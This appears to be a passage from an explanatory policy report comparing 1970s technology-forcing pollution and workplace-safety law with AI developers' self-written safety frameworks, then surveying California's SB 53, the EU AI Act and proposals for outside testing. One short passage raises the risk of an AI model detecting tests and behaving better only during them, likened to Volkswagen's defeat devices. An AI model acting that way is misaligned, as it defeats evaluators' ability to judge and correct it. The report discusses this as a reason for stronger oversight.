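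The delay is evidence that a developer will sometimes slow down without a rule forcing it to. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would have honored its old pause commitment, which could have stopped training for years rather than weeks. A company that delays voluntarily decides how long the delay lasts and what conditions end it. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, whereas under version 2.2 it would have had to wait until its security met the standard.

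## What happened when laws demanded more than industry could do?

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped requiring itself to secure its most dangerous models against theft by states, partly because it thought a company could not do this alone. Companies have made similar arguments to regulators for decades, saying that limits on pollution and workplace poisons were impossible to meet, and some of those companies were right.

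American law handles this problem in two main ways. A technology-forcing standard requires more than industry can do when lawmakers adopt it, so companies have to invent a way to comply. A feasibility-limited standard may require only what a regulator or court judges that industry can do. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) calls the Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous technology-forcing law in US history, because it set emissions limits that no existing technology could meet.

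### A 90% cut in car emissions

In the late 1960s, federal limits on car pollution could be no stricter than existing technology allowed. This gave carmakers little reason to improve the technology, since a better device could lead to a stricter limit. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case.

Congress changed its approach with a new law on 31 December 1970, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (D.C. Circuit, 1973). The law required new cars, from the 1975 model year, to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned this into limits of 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, which cars had to meet for 50,000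 miles.

Congress wasn't sure that carmakers could do this, so it let them apply for a single one-year delay. The EPA could grant it only if four conditions held:

1. The delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
2. The company had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
3. The company had established that effective technology was not available in time.
4. Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information had indicated that the technology was available.

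A carmaker that said the standard was too hard still had to convince an agency to give it more time. The agency could also consult independent scientists, and the courts could review its decision.

### Who had to prove what

Five companies applied for a delay in the spring of 1972. The EPA had results from about 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, adjusted the results for factors such as wear and the amount of lead in fuel. He concluded that the companies had not shown that the technology was unavailable, and in May he refused the delay.

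Four of the companies sued, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA administrator. The judges divided the burden of proof according to who had the information. The companies had to produce their test results, which showed that no car had met the standard for its full life. The EPA then had to show that its more optimistic predictions were reliable.

The court found that the EPA had not done so. The agency had predicted that emissions from Ford's cars would fall as the cars aged, but did not explain why they would. For General Motors, it had taken emissions from cars without catalytic converters and estimated how much a converter tested mainly on Fords would reduce them. The National Academy of Sciences had also concluded that the technology was "not available at this time".

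The judges then asked which mistake would do more harm. If the EPA wrongly granted a delay, the extra pollution would be fairly small, because the 1974 limits had already cut hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 69% from uncontrolled levels. If it wrongly refused a delay, it could disrupt an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. In theory the EPA could shut the industry down, but the judges thought the power to do so "would undoubtedly never be exercised".

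An EPA official had argued that refusing to relax the standard was the safer mistake, because the agency could still relax it later if no one met it. The judges answered that a late change would punish whichever company had prepared best. Pollution controls made cars perform worse, so a company that had redesigned its cars to comply would have to compete with rivals whose cars drove better. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors at the time, so a late change would have hurt it more.

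The court argued that a limited exception, or "safety valve", lets regulators apply a strict rule more firmly, as long as the rule comes back into force. Here the deadline would move to 1976, and the EPA had no power to extend it again. The judges also suggested interim limits, so that companies would have to make some progress during the extra year.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could assess the EPA's statistics. He thought the court should instead have required the agency to let others challenge its methods before deciding.

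### More time, with conditions

Ruckelshaus granted the delay on 11 April 1973. Much had changed in the previous eleven months. According to his ruling, reprinted in the US Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), six cars from General Motors' latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles. Three met the standard, and two more came close.

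This time the agency's staff analyzed each company's engines separately and made deliberately cautious predictions. They estimated that General Motors could meet the 1975 limits with at least 93% of its sales, Ford with 55%, American Motors and International Harvester with 26%, and Chrysler with none. That came to about two thirds of the market, which Ruckelshaus considered too little to satisfy demand.

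Ruckelshaus was even more worried about production. The industry would have had to make and install more than ten million catalytic converters in the first year, with almost no experience of mass-producing them. He wrote that he might have discounted warnings about production problems if they had come only from the carmakers, who wanted the delay. But two companies that made converters or their parts also warned of problems, even though a delay would cost them sales.

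The extra year came with interim limits. The table gives them in grams per mile.

| Limit | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 limits | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1975 interim limits, most of the country | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1975 interim limits, California | 0.9 | 9 |
| Limits originally due in 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

The national interim limits were more than halfway from the 1974 limits to the ones Congress had set. Carmakers could meet them on most models without converters. Ruckelshaus expected every new passenger car with a conventional engine to need a converter in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. Each company would so have to learn to make converters during the delay, but a production problem would not stop the whole industry.

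The ruling also shows that a penalty can be too severe for a regulator to impose. Chrysler had done the least to prepare. It had spent about a third as much on emissions control per dollar of sales as Ford and General Motors had, and it had passed over the most experienced converter supplier, apparently to save about $5 a car. Ruckelshaus still gave it the same extra year as the other companies. He accepted "with serious reservations" that Chrysler had acted in good faith. He said the decisive reason was that finding otherwise could force the company to close in 1975, which would hurt its workers and suppliers.

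### Converters arrive and the deadline moves again

Carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most new American cars in the 1975 model year. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes how the EPA also required unleaded fuel for these cars, because lead ruins the catalyst. In a research review, *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, Hart (2018) reports that the converters were much cheaper than carmakers had expected and credits a company new to the car industry with introducing them.

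The original limits took longer. Congress postponed them in 1974, during an oil crisis that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Time for a U-Turn* (2017) describes as an opportunity for the industry. The EPA granted another year in 1975 because it feared that converters would produce sulfuric acid. In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. It also permanently loosened a planned limit on nitrogen oxides, from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

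The deadline that the court had treated as absolute slipped by another four or five years. But the interim limits stayed in force, and cars never returned to 1974 pollution levels. New cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026). The air stayed dirtier for years because of the delays, but the law still achieved most of what Congress wanted.

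Congress was stricter about factories and power plants. Union Electric, a utility serving St. Louis, said it could not meet Missouri's limits on sulfur dioxide at three coal-fired plants. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not reject a state's clean-air plan because a company found it technologically or economically infeasible. The company could still ask Missouri for an exemption, but the state would decide whether to grant it.

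Hart reports that the utilities were also wrong about the cost of such limits. They said that scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, would lead to bankruptcies, but the scrubbers proved inexpensive. The EPA had helped by partly funding three pilot plants that tested competing designs.

### "To the extent feasible"

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 looks more lenient because it tells the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". How lenient it is depends largely on what "feasible" means and who has to prove it.

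Textile companies argued that a limit on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease, was lawful only if its benefits justified its costs. The Supreme Court disagreed in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). The justices concluded that the Occupational Safety and Health Act does not require OSHA to weigh costs against benefits when it sets such standards (Environmental Law Reporter, 1981). They read "feasible" to mean capable of being done, so a limit could be expensive and still be feasible as long as the industry as a whole could survive it.

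OSHA's limit on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, shows that an industry can overestimate how hard a rule will be to meet. In 1974, several workers at a Kentucky plant were found to have died of a rare liver cancer. OSHA cut the permitted exposure from 500 parts per million to 1, averaged over a working day. The industry said it could not meet this limit and predicted enormous job losses. A federal appeals court upheld the limit in 1975, and most manufacturers met it within about two years, at a small fraction of the cost they had forecast.

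In the lead case, the court went further and let OSHA require technology that companies had not yet developed. OSHA proposed a limit of 100 micrograms of lead per cubic meter of air in 1975 and later adopted a limit of 50, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC v. Marshall* (1980). In August 1980 the appeals court in Washington upheld most of the rule. OSHA had to show a reasonable possibility that a typical company could develop and install the necessary controls in most of its operations, but it didn't have to prove that any plant already met the limit.

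OSHA had to show this separately for each industry, and it sometimes failed. OSHA (1981) records that the court returned the rule for industries where the agency had not given enough evidence or adequate reasons. Six industries were still disputing OSHA's findings when the D.C. Circuit (1991) heard the case again eleven years later. Putting the burden of proof on the regulator protected companies from impossible demands, but it also let them delay rules they were able to meet.

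Workers got some protection sooner. The court had suspended the requirement to install engineering controls in March 1979, but it let OSHA start enforcing the exposure limit and the requirements for air monitoring, medical checks and the removal of workers at risk. Employers could use respirators to reduce exposure in the meantime. The final rule also lowered the limit in stages. The largest smelters had to get down to 200 micrograms immediately and to 100 within three years, but had ten years to reach 50 without relying on respirators.

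OSHA could require a result that would probably take new technology to achieve, but it could not order companies to do open-ended research. Its rule on fumes from coke ovens ordered manufacturers to do such research if existing controls fell short. They objected in *American Iron and Steel Institute v. Occupational Safety and Health Admin*, and in 1978 the appeals court struck down that part of the rule.

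### California's electric cars

Industries that say a standard is impossible are sometimes right, at least for a while. In 1990 California required the largest carmakers to make cars with no exhaust emissions 2% of their sales in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-powered cars.

The batteries did not improve fast enough. In March 1996 California dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the one for 2003. In return, the carmakers agreed to put up to 3,750 cars with advanced batteries on the road and to sell cleaner gasoline cars across the country. California later loosened the 2003 quota.

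Hart calls the original mandate "a good example of overreach" and writes that it led to a decade of lobbying and lawsuits but few new vehicles. He attributes the difference from earlier successes to the state of the technology. Companies tend to invent when they can see a promising way to comply at a reasonable cost, and to fight the rule when they can't. Some test cars with converters had met the emissions limits by 1973, but no carmaker facing the original mandate had a battery that would make an electric car affordable.

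A regulator can't always tell these cases apart in advance, since carmakers opposed both rules. California's experience supports reviewing a difficult standard before its deadline. It also shows what a regulator can get in exchange for relaxing one.

### What decided the outcomes

Hart identifies twelve conditions that make companies more likely to respond to regulation by innovating, and warns that none of them guarantees success. The table compares the standards on four questions about how they worked that seem especially relevant to AI developers.

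| Question | Car emissions, 1973 | Lead, 1980 | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the standard? | Congress | OSHA | The developer |
| Who judged whether it was feasible? | The EPA, using an independent study, with review by a court | OSHA, with review by a court | The developer |
| Who had to prove what? | Companies had to show that they couldn't comply, and the EPA had to support its predictions | OSHA had to show that each industry could comply | The developer sets its own burden of proof and can change it |
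| What happened during a delay? | Stricter interim limits | Staged limits and respirators | Whatever the developer decides |

The EPA could judge feasibility because it could get evidence that companies did not want to share. When it suspected that Chrysler had not made a real effort, it subpoenaed six volumes of documents. It also called the companies' suppliers and rivals as witnesses. The settlement of the 1969 lawsuit had barred carmakers from sharing research on emissions controls, so at first there was little shared knowledge of what was possible. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency built that knowledge through technical assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975.

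No one has comparable powers under a developer's framework. METR saw Anthropic's internal data only because Anthropic invited it to. When Anthropic decided that it could not meet its security requirement alone, no outside body had examined its staff, plans and spending to check whether that was true.

The vinyl chloride and scrubber cases are a good reason to want such an examination. The companies knew more about their plants than anyone else, and they still greatly overestimated how hard it would be to comply. Some may have exaggerated on purpose, while others may not have known what they could do until they had to try.

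The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. In 1973 the companies' tests and the EPA's predictions conflicted, and the court's view of who had to prove what decided the case. Anthropic was free to drop the burden of proof it had put on itself, but a carmaker could not have done this because only Congress could change the conditions for a delay.

The car industry's experience suggests that a regulator will hesitate to use a penalty that would close a major company, and that companies know this. A pause commitment has the same weakness. Karnofsky doubted that any developer's own policy would make it pause for long, much as the judges doubted that the EPA would ever shut down Ford. Smaller penalties would be more believable. For example, a developer could limit a model to fewer users, or stop using it for research, until a particular safeguard was ready.

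The clearest difference is that the EPA and OSHA required better protection than before when they gave companies more time, while Anthropic set only nonbinding goals. When Anthropic dropped its requirement for security that could withstand state attackers, it kept the protections it already had, which is like keeping the 1974 limits in force, but it set no required intermediate level or new deadline.

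A version of the 1973 approach might have required security against well-funded criminal groups within a year and against most states within three years. Anthropic could have used the extra time without giving up the goal. It might have missed the later deadline, as the carmakers missed theirs, but outsiders could have seen by how much.

The car case supports Anthropic in one respect. The D.C. Circuit worried about regulators who keep an unrealistic standard and relax it at the last minute, and Anthropic avoided this by changing its policy early. OpenAI, by contrast, did not write its Critical standard until it had a model that might need it.

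### Where the comparison fails

Regulators could measure what they were regulating, but no one can measure the risk of a catastrophe from an AI model in the same way. The EPA could put a car on a test stand and measure the grams of carbon monoxide it emitted per mile, and OSHA could sample the air in a smelter. Two honest laboratories would get roughly the same result.

Forcing new technology is harder in AI because safety is harder to measure. A carmaker could test whether its cars met the limit of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. A developer that must make a "strong argument" for safety has no comparable test, so a regulator would have more trouble proving that it had failed. Interim limits would also be harder to set, since no one could say how to measure half as much risk.

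Some safeguards are easier to measure than the risk they reduce. An outsider can test how often a filter blocks known attacks, how quickly a monitoring system raises an alarm, or whether a team of hired experts can steal a file. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons are probably the closest thing in AI to the catalytic converter, and they came from a requirement that people could at least partly test. A law could force progress on measures like these, but a developer might meet every requirement and still have a dangerous model.

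Even good measurements can be misleading. Hart recalls that Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with "defeat devices", which detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. An AI model that can tell when it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes seems to, might similarly behave better only during tests, even if its developer didn't intend it.

The court in 1973 favored a delay because another year of somewhat dirtier cars would do limited damage, but wrongly allowing a developer to release an AI model could do far more. A court that compared the harm from each possible mistake in the same way might therefore be much stricter with AI. But it would first need some idea of how likely a catastrophe was, and experts disagree about this far more than engineers disagreed about exhaust fumes.

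How fast the technology changes also matters. Carmakers had four years between the law and its first deadline, and needed about two years to prepare each new model. The lead case spent more than a decade in the courts. If an AI regulator took even two years to establish what was feasible, developers would already have replaced the models it was studying.

The emissions limits applied to every car sold in the United States, including imports, so no carmaker lost customers to a rival that was allowed to pollute more. Anthropic's promise applied only to Anthropic, which makes the developers' position more understandable. The history of these laws is therefore good evidence that industries can do more than they say they can when everyone has to comply, but much weaker evidence about what one company can achieve by itself.

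### Lessons that others have drawn for AI

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, compares a vetoed California bill on advanced AI with laws from the Industrial Revolution. It cites Britain's Red Flag Acts, which at one time required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle, as an example of rules that did unintended harm. Unlike the emissions limits, these Acts told people what to do instead of what to achieve, so even a better-designed vehicle would have had to go just as slowly.

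The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions* (2023) proposes a body modeled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The Institute's tests turned safety features from a burden into a selling point, because buyers could compare cars. A similar body for AI would take over safety measurement from the developers. But car buyers want to survive a crash, whereas most users of an AI model would not be endangered by its misuse, so they may have less reason to choose the safest one.

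AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that a strong safety culture can come before regulation, citing nuclear plants, air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where people manage dangerous technology reliably. That would help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes done more than their frameworks required. But the carmakers of the 1960s also had years to act voluntarily, and they made little progress until Congress set a numerical target and a deadline.

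## Can a developer still lower its own bar under current law?

Yes, though it usually has to do so openly. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but they can rewrite those frameworks if they publish the new text and a reason. The European Union is stricter because its regulator can dispute a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable. Neither has set a single fixed limit that applies to every company, as Congress did for car exhaust.

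### California's duty to follow a published framework

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these developers must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework.

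The biggest change is that California now legally requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Previously, a developer that ignored its framework risked only embarrassment. The state's attorney general can now seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which lawmakers reduced from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

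California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) largely lets developers decide what goes in their frameworks. They must explain how they define their thresholds and apply their safeguards, but they can choose both. This gives them an incentive to promise less, because the more they promise, the more they can be fined for. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have set a minimum by forbidding the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

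Under SB 53, developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification". That could matter, since Anthropic described its disputed 2025 change to the rule on insiders as "minor".

SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only inside the company. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and the developer must send summaries of its assessments of that risk to California's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are confidential, so the public could see that a company had loosened its internal rules but not how much risk the company thought this created.

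### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". CSET's *How to Comply with the AI Act* (2025) explains that these are currently models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, their developers have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

The Code of Practice describes one way to comply with the Act. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the Code a "voluntary tool" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A developer that declines to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, must still show that it meets the Act's requirements.

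The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, but the developer has to justify its criteria and allow a safety margin. It can go on developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under those criteria. A template that METR (2025) based mainly on the Code has a section on how the developer will make this decision.

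A developer can change its framework, but the framework must remain "state-of-the-art", and the developer must record what it changed and why. It then has five business days to give the European Commission's AI Office the unredacted text. The public may see much less, since developers publish high-level summaries when this is needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

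The Code treats rivals' models differently than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks do. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip independent testing if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. A careless rival's model would not qualify for this comparison. A developer might still argue in its own criteria that its model adds little to the danger from other models. But the Code concerns the risks from the developer's own model, so the AI Office would have good grounds to object.

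The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers to impose a minimum standard in a particular case, even though no one has written one in advance.

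### New York, Illinois and the White House

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework they write themselves.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The final law does not require them. Audits make it harder for a company to ignore its framework or misreport its actions, but they don't prevent it from lowering its standards unless the auditor can also reject the framework itself.

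On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his earlier proposal for embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court.

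### A safeguard deleted a week before release

Suppose a developer's framework bars releasing a model until outside experts have tried and failed to get past its bioweapon filters. The tests are running late. The developer deletes the requirement on 1 March and releases the model on 8 March.

If the developer had released the model without changing its framework, it would have broken California's SB 53. It probably avoids this by deleting the requirement first. It has until 31 March, 23 days after the release, to publish the new framework and a justification. The state could argue that the developer had to follow the old version until it published the new one, and SB 53 doesn't clearly settle this. A cautious developer would therefore publish the change before releasing the model. The developer would also have to avoid misleading the public about whether it had followed its framework. But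 SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to reject its justification for the change.

In the EU, a developer that had signed the Code would have to give the AI Office the new framework around the time of release. It would also have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable without the tests. The Commission could demand the evidence, test the filters and order the company to restrict the model, though it doesn't approve models in advance. Its powers are only four months old, so it is hard to predict how readily it would use them.

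| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it set a minimum? | Does it forbid weakening? | Does it make weakening visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No | Yes, within 30 days if the change is material |
| EU AI Act and Code | In force; the Code is voluntary | Only in general terms, which the Commission can apply to a particular model | Only if the weaker framework no longer meets the Act or the Code | Yes to the AI Office, less to the public |
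| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | No | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Not through audits alone | Not through audits alone | Audits could reveal it |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No enforceable one | No | Only if companies follow it |

### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework, not its RSP, to comply with SB 53. It says in the RSP that it wants to focus the policy on the most important protections instead of expanding it "to address every obligation we face".

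It also gives the more specific reason that the two documents define catastrophic risk differently. In the RSP, the term means dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". SB 53's threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Using one document for both definitions could be confusing.

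Anthropic keeps its RSP separate from its SB 53 compliance framework and calls the RSP voluntary, so California's duty to comply probably applies only to the compliance framework. If so, Anthropic could miss an RSP commitment without breaking SB 53, as long as it followed the compliance framework and didn't mislead anyone. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. The law would probably have allowed that change even if the RSP had been Anthropic's compliance framework, because Anthropic published the new text and its reasons.

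Nathan Calvin, of the AI safety group Encode, called the compliance framework a weaker alternative and said it contained "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Zvi Mowshowitz, whose blog thezvi carries Amodei's reply in full, wrote that Amodei defended both this framework and the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility.

Flexibility is a reasonable argument for a company to keep ambitious research goals out of a document it can be fined for violating, but a less convincing one for leaving out firm rules on internal use. A company can satisfy SB 53 by describing how it manages the risks of internal use, without promising to hold a model back. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has published a separate framework for regulators.

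### Taking the decision away from developers

Anthropic writes in its RSP that the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, proposed that the government be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. On 30 November, Amodei went further and proposed five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Mathur describe them as follows:

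1. Companies would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Evaluators working inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
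4. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

The rule on thresholds resembles the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would apply to every frontier developer. That would largely answer Anthropic's objection that a company pausing alone falls behind, at least among companies subject to US law. Amodei relies on stricter export controls to deal with Chinese rivals. He also wants states to be able to set stricter rules than the federal government, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

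Some critics think the plan is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". But the 60-day waiting period would have some effect. If new models kept arriving about six weeks apart, each one would be kept out of capability research until after its successor was finished, though researchers could still use older models.

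Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulators don't know how to tell which models will be dangerous, so companies might continue much as before "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, moving the decision to a regulator would not be enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

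Others think the government would have too much power. In August, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, attacked an earlier plan for a testing body as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicts that models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead. A firm deadline for the regulator's decision would reduce that risk, but it might force the regulator to decide before finishing its tests.

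In response to the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would hold this power, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also expected the largest companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei does call for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but that wouldn't stop large companies from influencing the rules.

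Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of the principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill it has supported is an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. Bullock suggests that lawmakers write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

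Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Senate Democrats have said AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass, so Democrats would need enough Republican votes to override the veto.
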